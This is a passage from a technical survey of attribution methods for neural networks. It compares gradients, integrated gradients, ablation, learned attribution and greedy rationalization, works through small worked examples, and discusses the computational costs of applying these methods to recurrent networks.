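In a larger follow-up, *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions* (Ismail, Gunady and colleagues, 2020), the same group generated 70 artificial datasets and reported results only for networks that were more than 95% accurate, which removes the doubt about the early block. They replaced the inputs each method ranked highest with fresh noise and measured how far accuracy fell. For the LSTM, no method stood out clearly from a random ranking. The methods included integrated gradients and ablation as well as plain gradients, so the LSTM's late bias can't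 be the whole explanation.

For every type of network, the methods were usually better at finding the right time steps than the right features within a step. If one feature at a step scored highly, nearly all the others did too. This matters less for sparse differentiation, which only has to find the right steps. The benchmark's proposed improvement, temporal saliency rescaling, masks each step in turn, recalculates the whole saliency map and adds up the changes. It then does the same for single features at the steps that matter most. For one convolutional network, this raised a combined measure of precision and recall from 0.331 to 0.399 on one data set and from 0.225 to 0.335 on another. The rescaling needs at least one extra gradient calculation for every step.

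### A zero derivative in the running maximum

Fading explains why an important input can have a very small derivative. A derivative of exactly zero can be misleading for another reason, which has nothing to do with distance. Consider again the network that predicts the largest number it has read so far. For inputs that are never negative, a ReLU network can do this with two units:

aₜ = ReLU(aₜ₋₁ + bₜ₋₁ − xₜ)

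bₜ = ReLU(xₜ)

yₜ = aₜ + bₜ

The sum a + b is the current maximum. The unit b stores the newest input, and a stores the amount by which the old maximum exceeds it. After the inputs 5, 1, 1 and 4, a is 1, b is 4 and the prediction is 5.

The derivatives of that prediction with respect to the four inputs are exactly 1, 0, 0 and 0. A small increase in the second input, for example, lowers a and raises b by the same amount, so the two effects cancel. With only one nonzero entry, the table is as sparse as it can be, without any threshold or truncation.

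If the second input changes from 1 to 9, the prediction becomes 9, although the derivative for that input had been zero. When the 9 arrives, a becomes inactive, the mask removes its row, and the old maximum no longer has any influence. The derivatives are now 0, 1, 0 and 0.

The second input's original derivative of zero was correct within its region, since the input could take any value from 0 to 5 without affecting the prediction if the others stayed fixed. But a derivative does not show how far an input is from the value at which it would start to affect the prediction. The fourth input also had a derivative of zero, though it was only 1 below the maximum and the second was 4 below.

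A score of zero also does not mean that the network's calculation ignores the input. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) lists a standard requirement called "dummy," under which an input with no effect on a function must receive a score of zero. The converse does not hold, because the second input scores zero for this sequence and nearby ones but can affect the running maximum for others.

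The nonzero derivative can also fail to predict the effect of a large change. Lowering the first input from 5 to 0 lowers the prediction only from 5 to 4, because the last input then determines the prediction. Extrapolating from the first input's derivative of 1 would give a drop of 5. If the last input had been 2, the prediction would have fallen by 3, with the same derivatives.

The column 1, 0, 0, 0 is right if the table is meant to show where the number 5 came from. It does not reveal the computation, because a network that always copied its first input would give the same column. A researcher could tell the two networks apart by collecting columns from many sequences, since the 1 moves with the largest number only in the network that compares its inputs. Small changes to a single sequence would not reveal that comparison. Similarly, once an early input has pushed a latch's unit close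 to its upper limit, the derivative for that input is nearly zero even if the prediction depends on it.

### Integrated gradients

The standard fix is integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) designed for functions that go flat. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* gives the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). As x goes from 0 to 2, f rises from 0 to 1, but it stops rising once x reaches 1. The derivative at 2 is therefore zero, even though the change in x caused the entire rise.

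Integrated gradients starts from a baseline x′ and moves in a straight line to the actual input x. It averages the derivative along the way and multiplies the average by the distance travelled:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, the derivative is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second half. The average derivative is 0.5 and the distance is 2, so the score is 1, which matches the full change in f. The scores for all the inputs always add up to the difference between the predictions for the input and the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness.

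The method still gives some inputs to a running maximum a score of zero, and which inputs those are depends on the baseline. For the inputs 5, 1, 1 and 4, with a baseline of 0 for each, the first input is the largest along the whole path from the baseline, so the scores are 5, 0, 0 and 0. If the second input starts at 9 instead and the others still start at 0, the second is the largest for the first 9/13 of the path. The scores are then about 1.54, −5.54, 0 and 0, which add up to −4, the change in the maximum from 9 to 5.

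Choosing a method also requires judging how to share credit. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the smaller of its two inputs, here 1 and 3, with a baseline of zero. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the 1. A method based on Shapley values, which introduces the inputs one at a time in every possible order and averages their effects, gives half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues accept that preferring one answer to the other is "somewhat subjective".

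One objection to relevance propagation is that it can give different scores for two networks that produce the same output for every input. Gradients and integrated gradients avoid this because they depend only on the function a network computes. That is an advantage for an influence table, which relates inputs to predictions. But someone who wants to know how a particular model reaches its answers should sometimes get different explanations for two networks that do the same job in different ways.

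Integrated gradients requires between 20 and 300 gradient calculations for each prediction, according to Sundararajan and colleagues. In a language model, most points along the path from the baseline to the input lie between real tokens. *Week 7*, Bau Lab's course notes on attribution, describes a 2024 variant that bends the path to stay closer to real words. *TIMING* (2025) adapts the method to time series, where the usual baseline is zero. Integrated gradients can recover influence that a single gradient misses where the function is flat, but it does not prevent gradients from fading in a recurrent network, because every derivative along the path is still a product of Jacobians.

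### The case for gradients

Plain gradients have clear advantages. They need only one backward pass for each score and don't require a baseline. They also use only the sequence the model actually read, whereas ablation and integrated gradients make the model process altered sequences, which may be unlike anything in its training data.

The saving in computation depends on how much of the influence table someone wants to fill. The figures below are for a sequence of 1,000 inputs with one score per prediction, and exclude the initial run of the network.

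| Method | Passes for the last prediction | Passes for all 1,000 predictions | Baseline needed |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Gradient | 1 | 1,000 | No |
| Integrated gradients | 20–300 | 20,000–300,000 | Yes |
| Replacing each input in turn | 1,000 | 1,000 | Yes |

For one prediction, the gradient takes far less compute than replacing the inputs one by one, but this advantage disappears for the whole table. A backward pass gives the influence of every input on one prediction, which is one column of the table, while a rerun with one input replaced gives that input's effect on every prediction, which is one row. Since sparse differentiation is meant to cover every position in a sequence, saving compute is a weaker reason to use gradients here than it would be for explaining a single answer.

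Gradients can also be more accurate than ablation. The 2019 study by Arras and colleagues trained 50 very small LSTMs to subtract the second of two marked numbers in a sequence from the first. A correct explanation would give the first number a score that rises with its value and the second a score that falls. Multiplying each derivative by its input produced scores that correlated with the two values at 0.98 and −0.99, and 98% of the total score went to the marked numbers. Setting each input to zero produced correlations of 0.99 and −0.69, and only 25% of the total score went to the marked numbers. These numbers were always between 0.5 and 1, so a zero in their place never occurred in training.

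Plain derivatives did very poorly in this study, but the test was unsuited to them. If a network subtracts perfectly, the derivatives are 1 and −1 whatever the two numbers are, so they can't rise or fall with the values. Multiplying each derivative by its input solves this but reintroduces a baseline, in this case zero.

Gradients at least reflect what a model has learned. According to Bau Lab, a 2018 study by Adebayo and colleagues found that plain and integrated gradients changed when the researchers replaced a trained network's weights with random ones. Guided backpropagation, a modified gradient method, gave similar-looking pictures for the trained and randomized networks.

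There is less evidence that keeping the largest gradients yields an explanation people can follow. In a LessWrong post, David Udell describes an attempt to do this in GPT-2 small, an early transformer. The project used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. It kept the features with the largest gradient-based scores at each layer and calculated their effects on one another. The strongest final feature matched the word or symbol the model was about to produce in only two of five prompts, and in those two the earlier features did little to explain why. Udell blames the local approximations at each layer. Five prompts are a small sample, and the model was not recurrent, but the procedure closely resembles truncation.

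One compromise is to use gradients to shortlist inputs and then test those inputs by changing them. Bau Lab recommends something similar, with gradients for exploration and ablation for checking. This works well if the derivatives have only put the inputs in slightly the wrong order. In the running maximum, however, the shortlist would contain only the 5, and replacing it with 0 would give a prediction of 4 without showing that the 4 came from the last input.

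## How it differs from ablation

Ablation means removing or replacing part of a network, or of its input, and measuring how the output changes. Setting each input of the running-total network to 0 and rerunning the network was an ablation. Unlike a derivative, an ablation shows the effect of a real change of any size.

Removing inputs one at a time can miss some causes that sparse differentiation should find. The result can also depend on what replaces the removed input.

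### Ways to ablate an input

The simplest way to ablate an input is to delete it and join the inputs on either side. *Representation of linguistic form and function in recurrent neural networks* (2016) describes an early version, the omission score, which measures how much a network's final hidden state changes when a word is missing. When the researchers deleted the word "baby" from a caption given to a network that matched captions to pictures, its best match became a picture of a man lying on a bed.

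Replacing the input with a baseline keeps the sequence the same length. A number might become 0, and a word's list of numbers might become all zeros or the list for some neutral token. Researchers can also leave the input in place but skip its state update, so the old state carries over unchanged (hₜ = hₜ₋₁). In a network with a single recurrent layer, this gives the same later predictions as deleting the input. In a language model with dozens of layers, they can skip the update in some layers and keep it in others.

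Deleting an input and replacing it with 0 can give different results because the network still reads the 0, which can change its state. Suppose a network outputs its state as its prediction, and the state follows the rule hₜ = 0.5hₜ₋₁ + xₜ. After the inputs 8 and 4, the prediction is 4 + 4 = 8. Replacing the 4 with 0 lowers the prediction to 4, since the previous state is still halved. Deleting the 4 leaves the prediction at 8, so the 4 seems to have no effect.

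In a gated linear recurrence, an ablation can remove just a token's write or skip its whole update. The reset in the running-total network has no write, so only skipping its update changes the last prediction.

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024) ablated tokens inside a recurrent language model by replacing what one token sends into the recurrent part of a layer with an average over 10,000 tokens of Wikipedia text. This stops the token's information from reaching any later position through that layer. They did this to ten layers at a time, on 700 facts. Blocking the words that specify what the question is about, such as "professionally played", lowered the probability of the correct answer by up to 50%.

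They found it hard to cut the link between one token and one later position, because each Mamba layer blends neighbouring tokens before they enter the state. In *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025) did cut single links, by calculating a table of token-to-token weights for these layers and setting individual entries to zero.

Ablation can delete an input or replace it with a baseline, and the choice affects how well the method works. *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement* (Poerner, Roth and Schütze, 2018) compared deleting words with replacing them with zeros. The networks read a sentence up to the verb and predicted whether the verb would be singular or plural, which usually depends on the subject. When a gated recurrent unit predicted correctly, the word with the largest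 effect was the subject 91% of the time with zeros and 81% of the time with deletion. For an LSTM, the figures were 86% and 79%. Always picking the word just before the verb would have found the subject 66% of the time.

Poerner and colleagues suggest that a placeholder disrupts a sentence less than a missing word does. This difference may matter most when a task depends on grammar. In *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019) got similar results whether they deleted up to three words from sentences in film reviews or replaced them with zeros.

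### The baseline problem

Any of these changes can give a network an input or state unlike those it was trained on. Deletion can leave an ungrammatical sentence, and a list of zeros may not represent any word. Skipping an update in only some layers can produce a combination of states that no text would produce. In a recurrent network, the problem can also spread, because every later step starts from the altered state.

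In Arras and colleagues' subtraction task, every training sequence contained two marked numbers, so the network had never processed a sequence with only one. They think this is why setting inputs to zero worked so badly. On an addition task, the same procedure gave 99.8% of the total score to the right numbers. Subtraction, unlike addition, requires the network to use its gates to keep track of which number came first, and a missing number may disrupt that.

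Most language models have no natural way to represent a missing input. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) points out that models that predict one token after another never learn to treat zeros or padding as missing information. Its own model was trained to fill in masked tokens at any position, so a mask represents missing information for that model. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) also replaces words with a mask token and describes the result as free of artefacts, which seems optimistic for any model that was not trained with the mask.

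Another option is to compare the original token with many alternatives. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) keeps the token's position but lets the token take any value in the vocabulary, so it compares knowing which word was there with not knowing. Bau Lab describes ReAGent, which substitutes plausible alternatives, for instance from another language model. These look more natural, but some, such as "Zurich" for "Geneva", may carry much of the same information as the original.

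Some findings hold when the baseline changes. *Jacobian Scopes* compared attribution methods by ablating the tokens each one ranked highest, replacing them first with zeros and then with padding tokens. On LLaMA and Qwen models, the paper's new methods ranked the same relative to older ones under both baselines. This supports comparisons averaged over many passages, though a single token's score could still change a lot.

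Interventions inside a network raise the same difficulty. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many kinds of intervention push internal states outside their natural range. The shift can be harmless or seriously misleading, depending on how the network responds to the new states.

Endy and colleagues stopped the last token from contributing to its own position in the final nine layers of Mamba-1, and the probability of the correct answer rose to nearly 1, whatever it had been before. They call this surprising and do not explain it. Removing information should not normally make a model almost certain of the right answer, so the intervention may have put the model in an unnatural state.

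### A network with two neurons

Even when every value is natural, the baseline can determine which input seems to matter. *AlgZoo*, the Alignment Research Center's collection of very small trained networks, comes with a two-neuron network whose weights researchers set by hand. It reads two numbers, x₀ and x₁, and picks out the second-largest, which is the smaller of the two.

The first number sets the two units, p and q:

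p = ReLU(x₀)

q = ReLU(−x₀)

The second number updates them:

p′ = ReLU(−p + q + x₁)

q′ = ReLU(p − q − x₁)

Since p − q always equals x₀, the new values are ReLU(x₁ − x₀) and ReLU(x₀ − x₁). The readout gives x₀ a score of p′ − q′ and x₁ a score of q′ − p′, and the network picks the number with the higher score. The second score minus the first is

Δ = 2(q′ − p′) = 2(x₀ − x₁)

So the network picks x₁ when Δ is positive and x₀ when it is negative. With x₀ = 2 and x₁ = 1, the units go from (2, 0) to (0, 1) and Δ is 2, so the network correctly picks x₁. The table shows the results of different ablations.

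| Change | New Δ | Network picks |
|---|---:|---|
| None | 2 | x₁ |
| x₀ set to 0 | −2 | x₀ |
| x₁ set to 0 | 4 | x₁ |
| x₀ set to 3 | 4 | x₁ |
| x₁ set to 3 | −2 | x₀ |
| x₀ skipped | −2 | x₀ |
| x₁ skipped | −4 | x₀ |

With a baseline of 0, only x₀ seems to matter, because ablating x₁ doesn't change the network's answer. With a baseline of 3, only x₁ seems to matter. Both baselines are plausible inputs for this task, since ARC tests its networks on numbers drawn from a bell curve centred on 0. Each result is correct for its baseline, but neither shows that the network compares the two numbers.

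Skipping the updates flips the answer in both cases, but skipping x₁ flips it for the wrong reason. After two updates, a positive value in the first unit means x₁ is larger. After one update, the 2 in that unit is just x₀, but the readout treats it as the result of a comparison.

The derivatives of Δ are +2 for x₀ and −2 for x₁, for every pair of numbers. Raising x₀ pushes the network towards x₁, and raising x₁ pushes it equally hard the other way. The derivatives capture the whole rule because Δ is linear in both inputs. In the running maximum, which is not linear, the derivatives did not show the comparison between inputs.

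Part of the problem is that the last column records only the answer. Setting x₀ to 0 lowers Δ by 4, and setting x₁ to 0 raises it by 2, so both inputs have an effect. An influence table with only the changes large enough to flip the answer would be sparser, but it would omit half of the comparison.

### Inputs that back each other up

Ablation can also miss an input completely, even when the table keeps every change in the output. Consider a latch, a network whose state rises with its inputs but cannot go above 1:

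hₜ = min(1, hₜ₋₁ + xₜ)

The network's state starts at 0, and its prediction at each step is its current state. The state is 1 after each of the inputs 2, 2 and 0, so the final prediction is 1.

The derivatives for both 2s are exactly zero, since the state stays at its limit if either changes slightly. The function has a corner at the final 0, where raising the input has no effect but lowering it lowers the prediction. Setting the first 2 to 0 leaves the prediction at 1, because the second 2 fills the latch. Setting the second 2 to 0 also changes nothing, and the last input is already 0, so the last column of the influence table is 0, 0, 0. But setting both 2s to 0 lowers the prediction to 0.

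This is overdetermination, in which an effect has several causes and each alone would have been enough. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) relates it to a debate in philosophy. According to the counterfactual theory associated with David Lewis, an effect depends on a cause if the effect would not have happened without the cause. In Ned Hall's counterexample, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. The bottle would still have broken if only one of them had thrown, so its breaking depends on neither throw. Lewis held that this kind of dependence is enough for causation but not required.

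Philosophers call the case preemption if Suzy's rock breaks the bottle before Billy's can. This fits the latch better, because the first 2 raises the state from 0 to 1, and the state is already 1 when the second arrives. Removing either 2 alone gives the same result, so it can't show which one set the state, but the order of the states can. Mueller mentions a theory that causation is the transfer of some quantity, and suggests that for LSTMs and state space models (the family that includes Mamba) this quantity could be related to the state carried from step to step.

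Several inputs in real text can often support the same prediction. A document might name a city twice, or contain several words that indicate its topic. In another experiment, Poerner and colleagues joined sentences from different newsgroup posts and had networks name a topic. They then checked whether the word with the highest score came from a post on that topic. For an LSTM, it did 54% of the time when they deleted single words and 77% when they deleted seven neighbouring words at once. For a gated recurrent unit, the rate rose only from 78% to 79%. Deleting groups also made it harder to locate a single important word. On the verb task, the gated recurrent unit's score fell from 81% to 76%.

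Complete redundancy may be less common. Mueller noted in 2024 that researchers had not yet found simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. When several parts of a network push towards the same result, their effects usually add up, so removing any one measurably changes the result. Ablation misses the latch's inputs only because the latch's state has a hard limit.

One remedy is to also test in the opposite direction, starting from the baseline sequence 0, 0, 0, which gives a prediction of 0, and restoring one input at a time. Restoring either 2 raises the prediction to 1, so this test finds both. But it misses inputs that affect the prediction only in combination. In the game where coins count only after the player has picked up a moneybag, restoring just the coin or just the moneybag earns no reward, whereas removing either one loses the reward.

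*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves that a similar mismatch can occur for the internal parts of an idealised network. Replacing one part's activity with its activity from a different run can flip a decision, even though removing any single part does not.

Another problem is that the first event in a chain of causes may not cause the last. Mueller retells Hall's story of a hiker who sees a boulder rolling towards him and ducks. He ducks because of the boulder and survives because he ducks, but he doesn't survive because of the boulder. Similarly, in the two-unit running maximum, a small input after a large one changes both units, but the changes cancel in the prediction. A method that traced influence one step at a time would need to check that the influence reaches the prediction. Ablating the input checks this directly, though it doesn't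 show the intermediate steps.

### The number of reruns

Testing every input separately takes one rerun per input. Arras and colleagues count T² steps to score T inputs, because each rerun reads the whole sequence. In a recurrent network, however, ablating an input doesn't change the states before it, so the rerun can start at that input. For 1,000 inputs, this reduces the work from 1,000,000 steps to 500,500.

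Finding inputs that can substitute for each other takes far more tests. In the latch example, a test must remove both 2s together, and a sequence of 1,000 inputs contains 499,500 pairs. If the same fact appeared five times, only a test that removed all five would reveal that the prediction depends on it. Testing every combination of 1,000 inputs would take 2¹⁰⁰⁰ tests, and computing exact Shapley values also takes exponential time. Mueller suggests a greedy search as a compromise.

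*DeltaTrace* (2026) reduces computation by ablating all the chosen tokens at once. It replaces them with the end-of-sequence marker, measures the change in the score, and divides that change among the tokens in a backward pass. A joint ablation would detect the 2s in the latch, but it can't determine how much credit each one deserves. The baseline is also questionable because models can give start- and end-of-sequence markers unusually high attention, which is why *Jacobian Scopes* avoids them.

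### Learning to predict the effects of ablation

One can also estimate the effects from a limited number of random ablations. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) describes a common way to do this for a passage written by a language model. Each source, which can be a token or a sentence in the text before the passage, has a 50% chance of being left out. The procedure records how likely the model still is to write the passage and repeats this with other random selections. It then gives each source a weight, so that the sum of the remaining sources' weights predicts the result.

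Cohen-Wang and colleagues used 32 to 256 ablations per passage and a fitting method that sets many of the weights to zero. They explain that this can work with fewer ablations than sources because a model often relies on only a few sources for a given passage. This idea is close to the first premise of sparse differentiation, although their evidence comes from transformers.

Random ablations can also detect the 2s in the latch. If the first 2 stays, the prediction is always 1. If it becomes 0, the prediction is 1 only when the second 2 stays, which happens half the time. Keeping the first 2 therefore raises the average prediction by 0.5, and so does keeping the second. But this effect halves with each additional 2. With ten 2s, keeping any one of them raises the average by only 1/512, which a few dozen random ablations would probably miss.

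These weights apply to a single passage, so the next passage needs new ablations. Cohen-Wang and colleagues wanted to learn from ablations once and then score new passages without any. Their method, AT2, uses the attention weights that a transformer has already calculated. A transformer has many attention heads, each with its own weights, and some heads are much better guides than others. AT2 learns one coefficient for each head:

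score of a source = Σ (coefficient of the head × attention the head gives to the source)

The sum includes every head in every layer. Training adjusts the coefficients until the scores predict the effects of random ablations as well as possible. Cohen-Wang and colleagues used 2,000 examples with 32 ablations each, or about 64,000 runs of the model. A method that needs 32 runs for every passage would reach the same total after 2,000 passages.

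Experiments tested AT2 on Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-3.5-mini and a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. One test removed the five highest-scoring sources and measured how much less likely the passage became. Another measured how well the scores predicted the effects of random ablations. AT2 consistently beat gradients and a plain average of the attention weights. It did about as well as weights fitted separately to each passage, even when the fitting used many ablations. Coefficients learned from a general dataset worked about as well as those learned from the task itself. Scoring a new passage took less than half as long as one run of the model and less than an eighth as long as one backward pass.

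A purely recurrent network keeps no separate entry for each earlier input and calculates no attention weights, so there is nothing to multiply by AT2's coefficients. The ablations used to train AT2 also depend on attention. Cohen-Wang and colleagues leave out a source by making every head ignore its tokens, so they don't need a replacement. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) similarly drops the attention scores for a piece of text and rescales the rest. For a purely recurrent network, researchers must instead choose between deleting the input, replacing it with a baseline and skipping its update.

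Gated linear recurrences are a partial exception. Mamba's recurrent layers have weights that resemble attention, and Endy and colleagues use these. The weight between two tokens combines how the earlier one enters the state, how much of it the gates let through, and how the later one reads the state. AT2 could in principle learn coefficients for these weights, but Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested it only on transformers. A tanh network has no such weights, because its state is not a sum of separate contributions. In a hybrid model, the ordinary attention weights would cover only the attention layers, which are a minority in models like Qwen3.5.

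*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) trains a language model to predict whether removing certain words, such as a hint in a multiple-choice question, would change another model's answer, and what the new answer would be. The training data consists of texts and the results of real ablations, and the method does not use attention weights as features, so it could be tried on a recurrent network. But the predictions would depend on how the researchers had removed the words.

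## Choosing the smallest set of inputs that suffices

Ablation starts with the full sequence and removes inputs, but a search can also start with almost none and add inputs until the original prediction returns. *Rationales for Sequential Predictions* (Vafa, Blei and colleagues, 2021) presents a method for this called greedy rationalization. Of existing methods, it is the closest to sparse differentiation because it gives each prediction in a sequence its own short list of earlier inputs. Vafa and colleagues tested it only on transformers. With a recurrent network, the search is slower and its results are harder to trust.

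### Greedy rationalization

For a prediction yₜ, the goal is to

minimise |S|, provided that the most likely next token given only S is yₜ

where S is a set of earlier tokens and |S| is the number of tokens in it. This is selection with one of the looser tests, since only the model's top choice has to survive.

In one example, GPT-2 reads "The Supreme Court on Tuesday rejected a challenge to the" and predicts "constitutionality". The method keeps "Supreme", "Court", "challenge" and the final "the", and leaves out "on Tuesday".

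The search works as follows:

1. Start with the token just before the prediction, which a transformer needs in order to predict anything.
2. Try adding each of the other earlier tokens to the set, one at a time, and run the model on each enlarged set.
3. Keep the token that gives the original prediction the highest probability.
4. Stop if the original prediction is now the most likely one. Otherwise, go back to step 2.

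Suppose the prediction is "bark" and the set so far contains only "dogs". Adding "hungry" gives "bark" a probability of 0.13, and adding "loud" gives it 0.41, so the search keeps "loud". The search always ends, because at worst the set grows to include the whole context.

The greedy search does not always find the smallest set. Vafa and colleagues compared it with an exhaustive search on 40 prompts and found that its sets were 1.2 times as large as the smallest ones on average. Six tokens or fewer were enough for these prompts, so the results may be worse in harder cases. The search does particularly badly with inputs that matter only in combination. In the game with coins and a moneybag, neither earns a reward alone, so the search has no basis for picking either in the first round.

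Finding the smallest set is NP-hard even with this loose test. A stricter test requires the prediction to stay the same whatever values the other inputs take. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) proves that this version is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, which computer scientists believe is harder still. Even checking one proposed set is difficult, because the check has to show that no change to the other inputs would alter the prediction. Programs called neural network verifiers can do this for some networks. As *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* describes, repeated checks can shrink a set until it is subset-minimal, meaning that no more inputs can be removed, though a different set may be smaller.

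Greedy rationalization takes much less computation than exhaustive search. Each round tries nearly every token in the context, but each run of the model reads only the few tokens in the set. A transformer's attention computation grows with the square of the number of tokens it reads, so Vafa and colleagues put the total at about m³t for a set of m tokens from a context of t. For ten tokens out of 1,000, that is a million units, the same as reading the full context once. On their test prompts, the greedy search took 0.30 seconds per prediction, while the exhaustive search took more than a minute even on the easier prompts.

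### Predictions from partial contexts

A model trained on complete texts may respond strangely to a few scattered words. When GPT-2 receives only the word "the", at any position except the first, its top prediction is another "the".

Vafa and colleagues fixed this with extra training. Half the time, the model trained on complete texts. The other half, it trained on random selections of tokens, and the size of each selection also varied at random. Without this variation in size, 99% of the selections would have contained between 464 and 560 of the 1,024 tokens, so the model would rarely have trained on short ones. The training took 15 hours on a single GPU and did not make the model worse at predicting complete texts.

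However, the lists then describe the retrained model. On one test, the greedy sets averaged 13.1 tokens for the original GPT-2 and 7.1 after the extra training. The original model may need more tokens because gaps in the text make its predictions worse, or the extra training may have made the new model depend on fewer tokens. The comparison can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Results against gradients and attention

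In the first test, GPT-2 had to complete a pair of related words. One prompt mentions a flight to Japan, then a nightmare about a grandmother as a distractor, and then a stay in "the capital", so the next word should be "Tokyo". The second test used 107 story passages in which a person needs the wider context to guess the last word. Volunteers had marked the words that let another person guess it.

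Vafa and colleagues built comparable sets from gradients and attention by adding tokens in the order of each method's scores until the model made its original prediction again. F1 measures agreement with the volunteers on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Method | Tokens kept, word pairs | Sets without distractor words | Tokens kept, stories | F1, stories |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Greedy rationalization | 7.1 | 43% | 17.9 | 0.35 |
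| Attention, all layers | 14.5 | 2% | 48.7 | 0.28 |
| Attention, last layer | 16.7 | 13% | 54.6 | 0.25 |
| Size of gradient | 22.5 | 6% | 60.2 | 0.22 |
| Integrated gradients | 28.1 | 0% | 62.8 | 0.21 |
| Gradient × input | 38.0 | 1% | 68.3 | 0.21 |

Greedy rationalization finds shorter sets partly because it searches for them, which the other methods do not. Its agreement with the volunteers is more independent evidence, but that also depends on the length of the sets. When each method had chosen only five tokens, attention averaged over all layers agreed with the volunteers better than greedy rationalization did. Attention was good at finding the first few relevant words but often failed to complete a set that restored the prediction.

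A translation test gave similar results. Vafa and colleagues joined unrelated pairs of sentences, so any word chosen from the wrong sentence was an error. Greedy sets contained an average of 0.12 such words from the source text, compared with 0.40 for the next best method, the size of the gradient. But when they checked only the first word each method chose against human word alignments, attention was right 66% of the time, greedy rationalization 64% and the size of the gradient 63%.

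These results come from old, small models. The GPT-2 model dates from 2019 and has 774 million parameters, and the translation model has 40 million.

### Sufficient and necessary inputs

Ordinary ablation tests whether an input is necessary, meaning that removing it alone changes the prediction. The necessary inputs can differ from the sufficient ones. In the latch, either 2 is sufficient and neither is necessary. In the running total of 3, 2, 5 and −5, the 5 is sufficient by itself, but all four inputs are necessary because removing any one changes the total. Listing only the 5 would leave out the −5, even though the total would have been 10 without it.

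The distractor sentences show the same gap in a language model. Vafa and colleagues used only prompts for which GPT-2 made the same prediction with and without the distractor, so the distractor was never necessary. Even so, 57% of the greedy sets included at least one distractor word. Such a word may help simply because it makes the other selected words look more like a sentence.

A sufficient set of inputs shows one way to get the prediction, which may not be how the model got it from the full text. To count as a causal explanation, the set would need a further test on the original sequence, such as removing those inputs together and checking whether the prediction changes.

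### Later searches

Greedy pruning runs the search in reverse. It starts with all the inputs, deletes the one whose removal does the least damage, and rescores the rest before the next deletion. *Do LLMs Encode Functional Importance of Reasoning Tokens?* (2026) applies this method to the reasoning that language models write out before an answer. Rescoring lets the method handle redundancy, since deleting one of the latch's 2s makes the other essential. The method would also keep both the coin and the moneybag. But pruning 1,000 inputs down to a handful takes about half a million runs for a single prediction, many of them on long sequences.

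*Through the Looking Glass* (2026) selects internal components of a model instead of inputs. It looks for the smallest set of components that reproduces a prediction when all other components at that position are set to zero. Across twelve models, random sets of the same size never reproduced a prediction, and sets of the highest-ranked components did so at most 22% of the time in any model. This favours selection over truncation, because components with high individual scores often don't reproduce the prediction together. On some predictions, however, the search runs out of attempts before it finds a sufficient set.

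Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, replace the search with training. Every component i, such as an attention head, gets a score sᵢ. At each training step, the method draws a random budget k and turns the scores into mask values between 0 and 1:

αᵢ = σ(sᵢ + c), with c chosen so that the values of α add up to k

Here σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A component with a mask value of 1 keeps its own activity, one with a value of 0 takes its activity from a run on a different input, and values in between blend the two. Training adjusts the scores so that the model keeps its original answer at every budget. This produces a single ranking, so the best ten components always include the best five.

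The method scores 5.6 on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, a standard comparison of ways to find the parts of a model that perform a task. The runner-up scores 1.95. Arora and colleagues point out that this score mostly reflects performance with large sets. On their own measure, which rewards small sets, the standard version beat integrated gradients or came close behind, depending on the type of component.

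This method has two limitations for sparse differentiation. First, it learns one ranking for a whole dataset, whereas each prediction needs its own set of inputs. Arora and colleagues suggest training a second model to produce scores for individual examples, but they have not done so. Second, its larger sets always contain its smaller ones, and the best sets may not. For the running total of 3, 2, 5 and −5, the best single input is the 5, but the best pair is 3 and 2, the only pair that gives the right total. Greedy rationalization also has this second limitation, because it never drops a token it has added.

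### The search in a recurrent network

The search has to run the recurrent network anew for each candidate set, and the length of each run depends on how the search handles the inputs outside the set. If it deletes them, the network processes only the inputs in the set, but if it replaces them with a baseline, the network has to process the whole sequence.

A run can resume from a saved state at the point where two candidate sets first differ. *Sparse Prefix Caching for Hybrid and Recurrent LLM Serving* (2026) does this to save work when several requests to a language model begin with the same text, storing the state at selected positions and recomputing the rest. The search has to save its states in advance because, as *WavePP* (2026) notes, a recurrent state generally can't be run backwards to recover an earlier one.

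The rough estimates below assume a sequence of 1,000 inputs, sets of ten inputs, and a separate search for each prediction. Reading the sequence once takes 1,000 steps.

| Inputs outside the set | Steps for the last prediction | Steps for all 1,000 predictions |
|---|---:|---:|
| Deleted | 55,000 | 28 million |
| Replaced, with saved states | 5 million | 1.7 billion |

Deleting inputs takes about 90 times less computation for the last prediction, but it also removes the time between inputs. If the network that halves its state at each step and then adds the new input reads an 8 and then ten zeros, its prediction is about 0.008. Deleting the zeros changes the prediction to 8, which restores the full effect of an input that had almost faded from the state. Vafa and colleagues avoid part of this problem in transformers because each token they keep retains its original position number. A purely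 recurrent network usually has no position numbers, so skipping hundreds of updates puts an early word right next to the prediction. Replacing inputs with a baseline instead of deleting them preserves the timing, but the search then takes far more steps.

Extra training on incomplete sequences does not require an attention mechanism, so it could help a recurrent network handle missing inputs. However, it would again change the network being studied.

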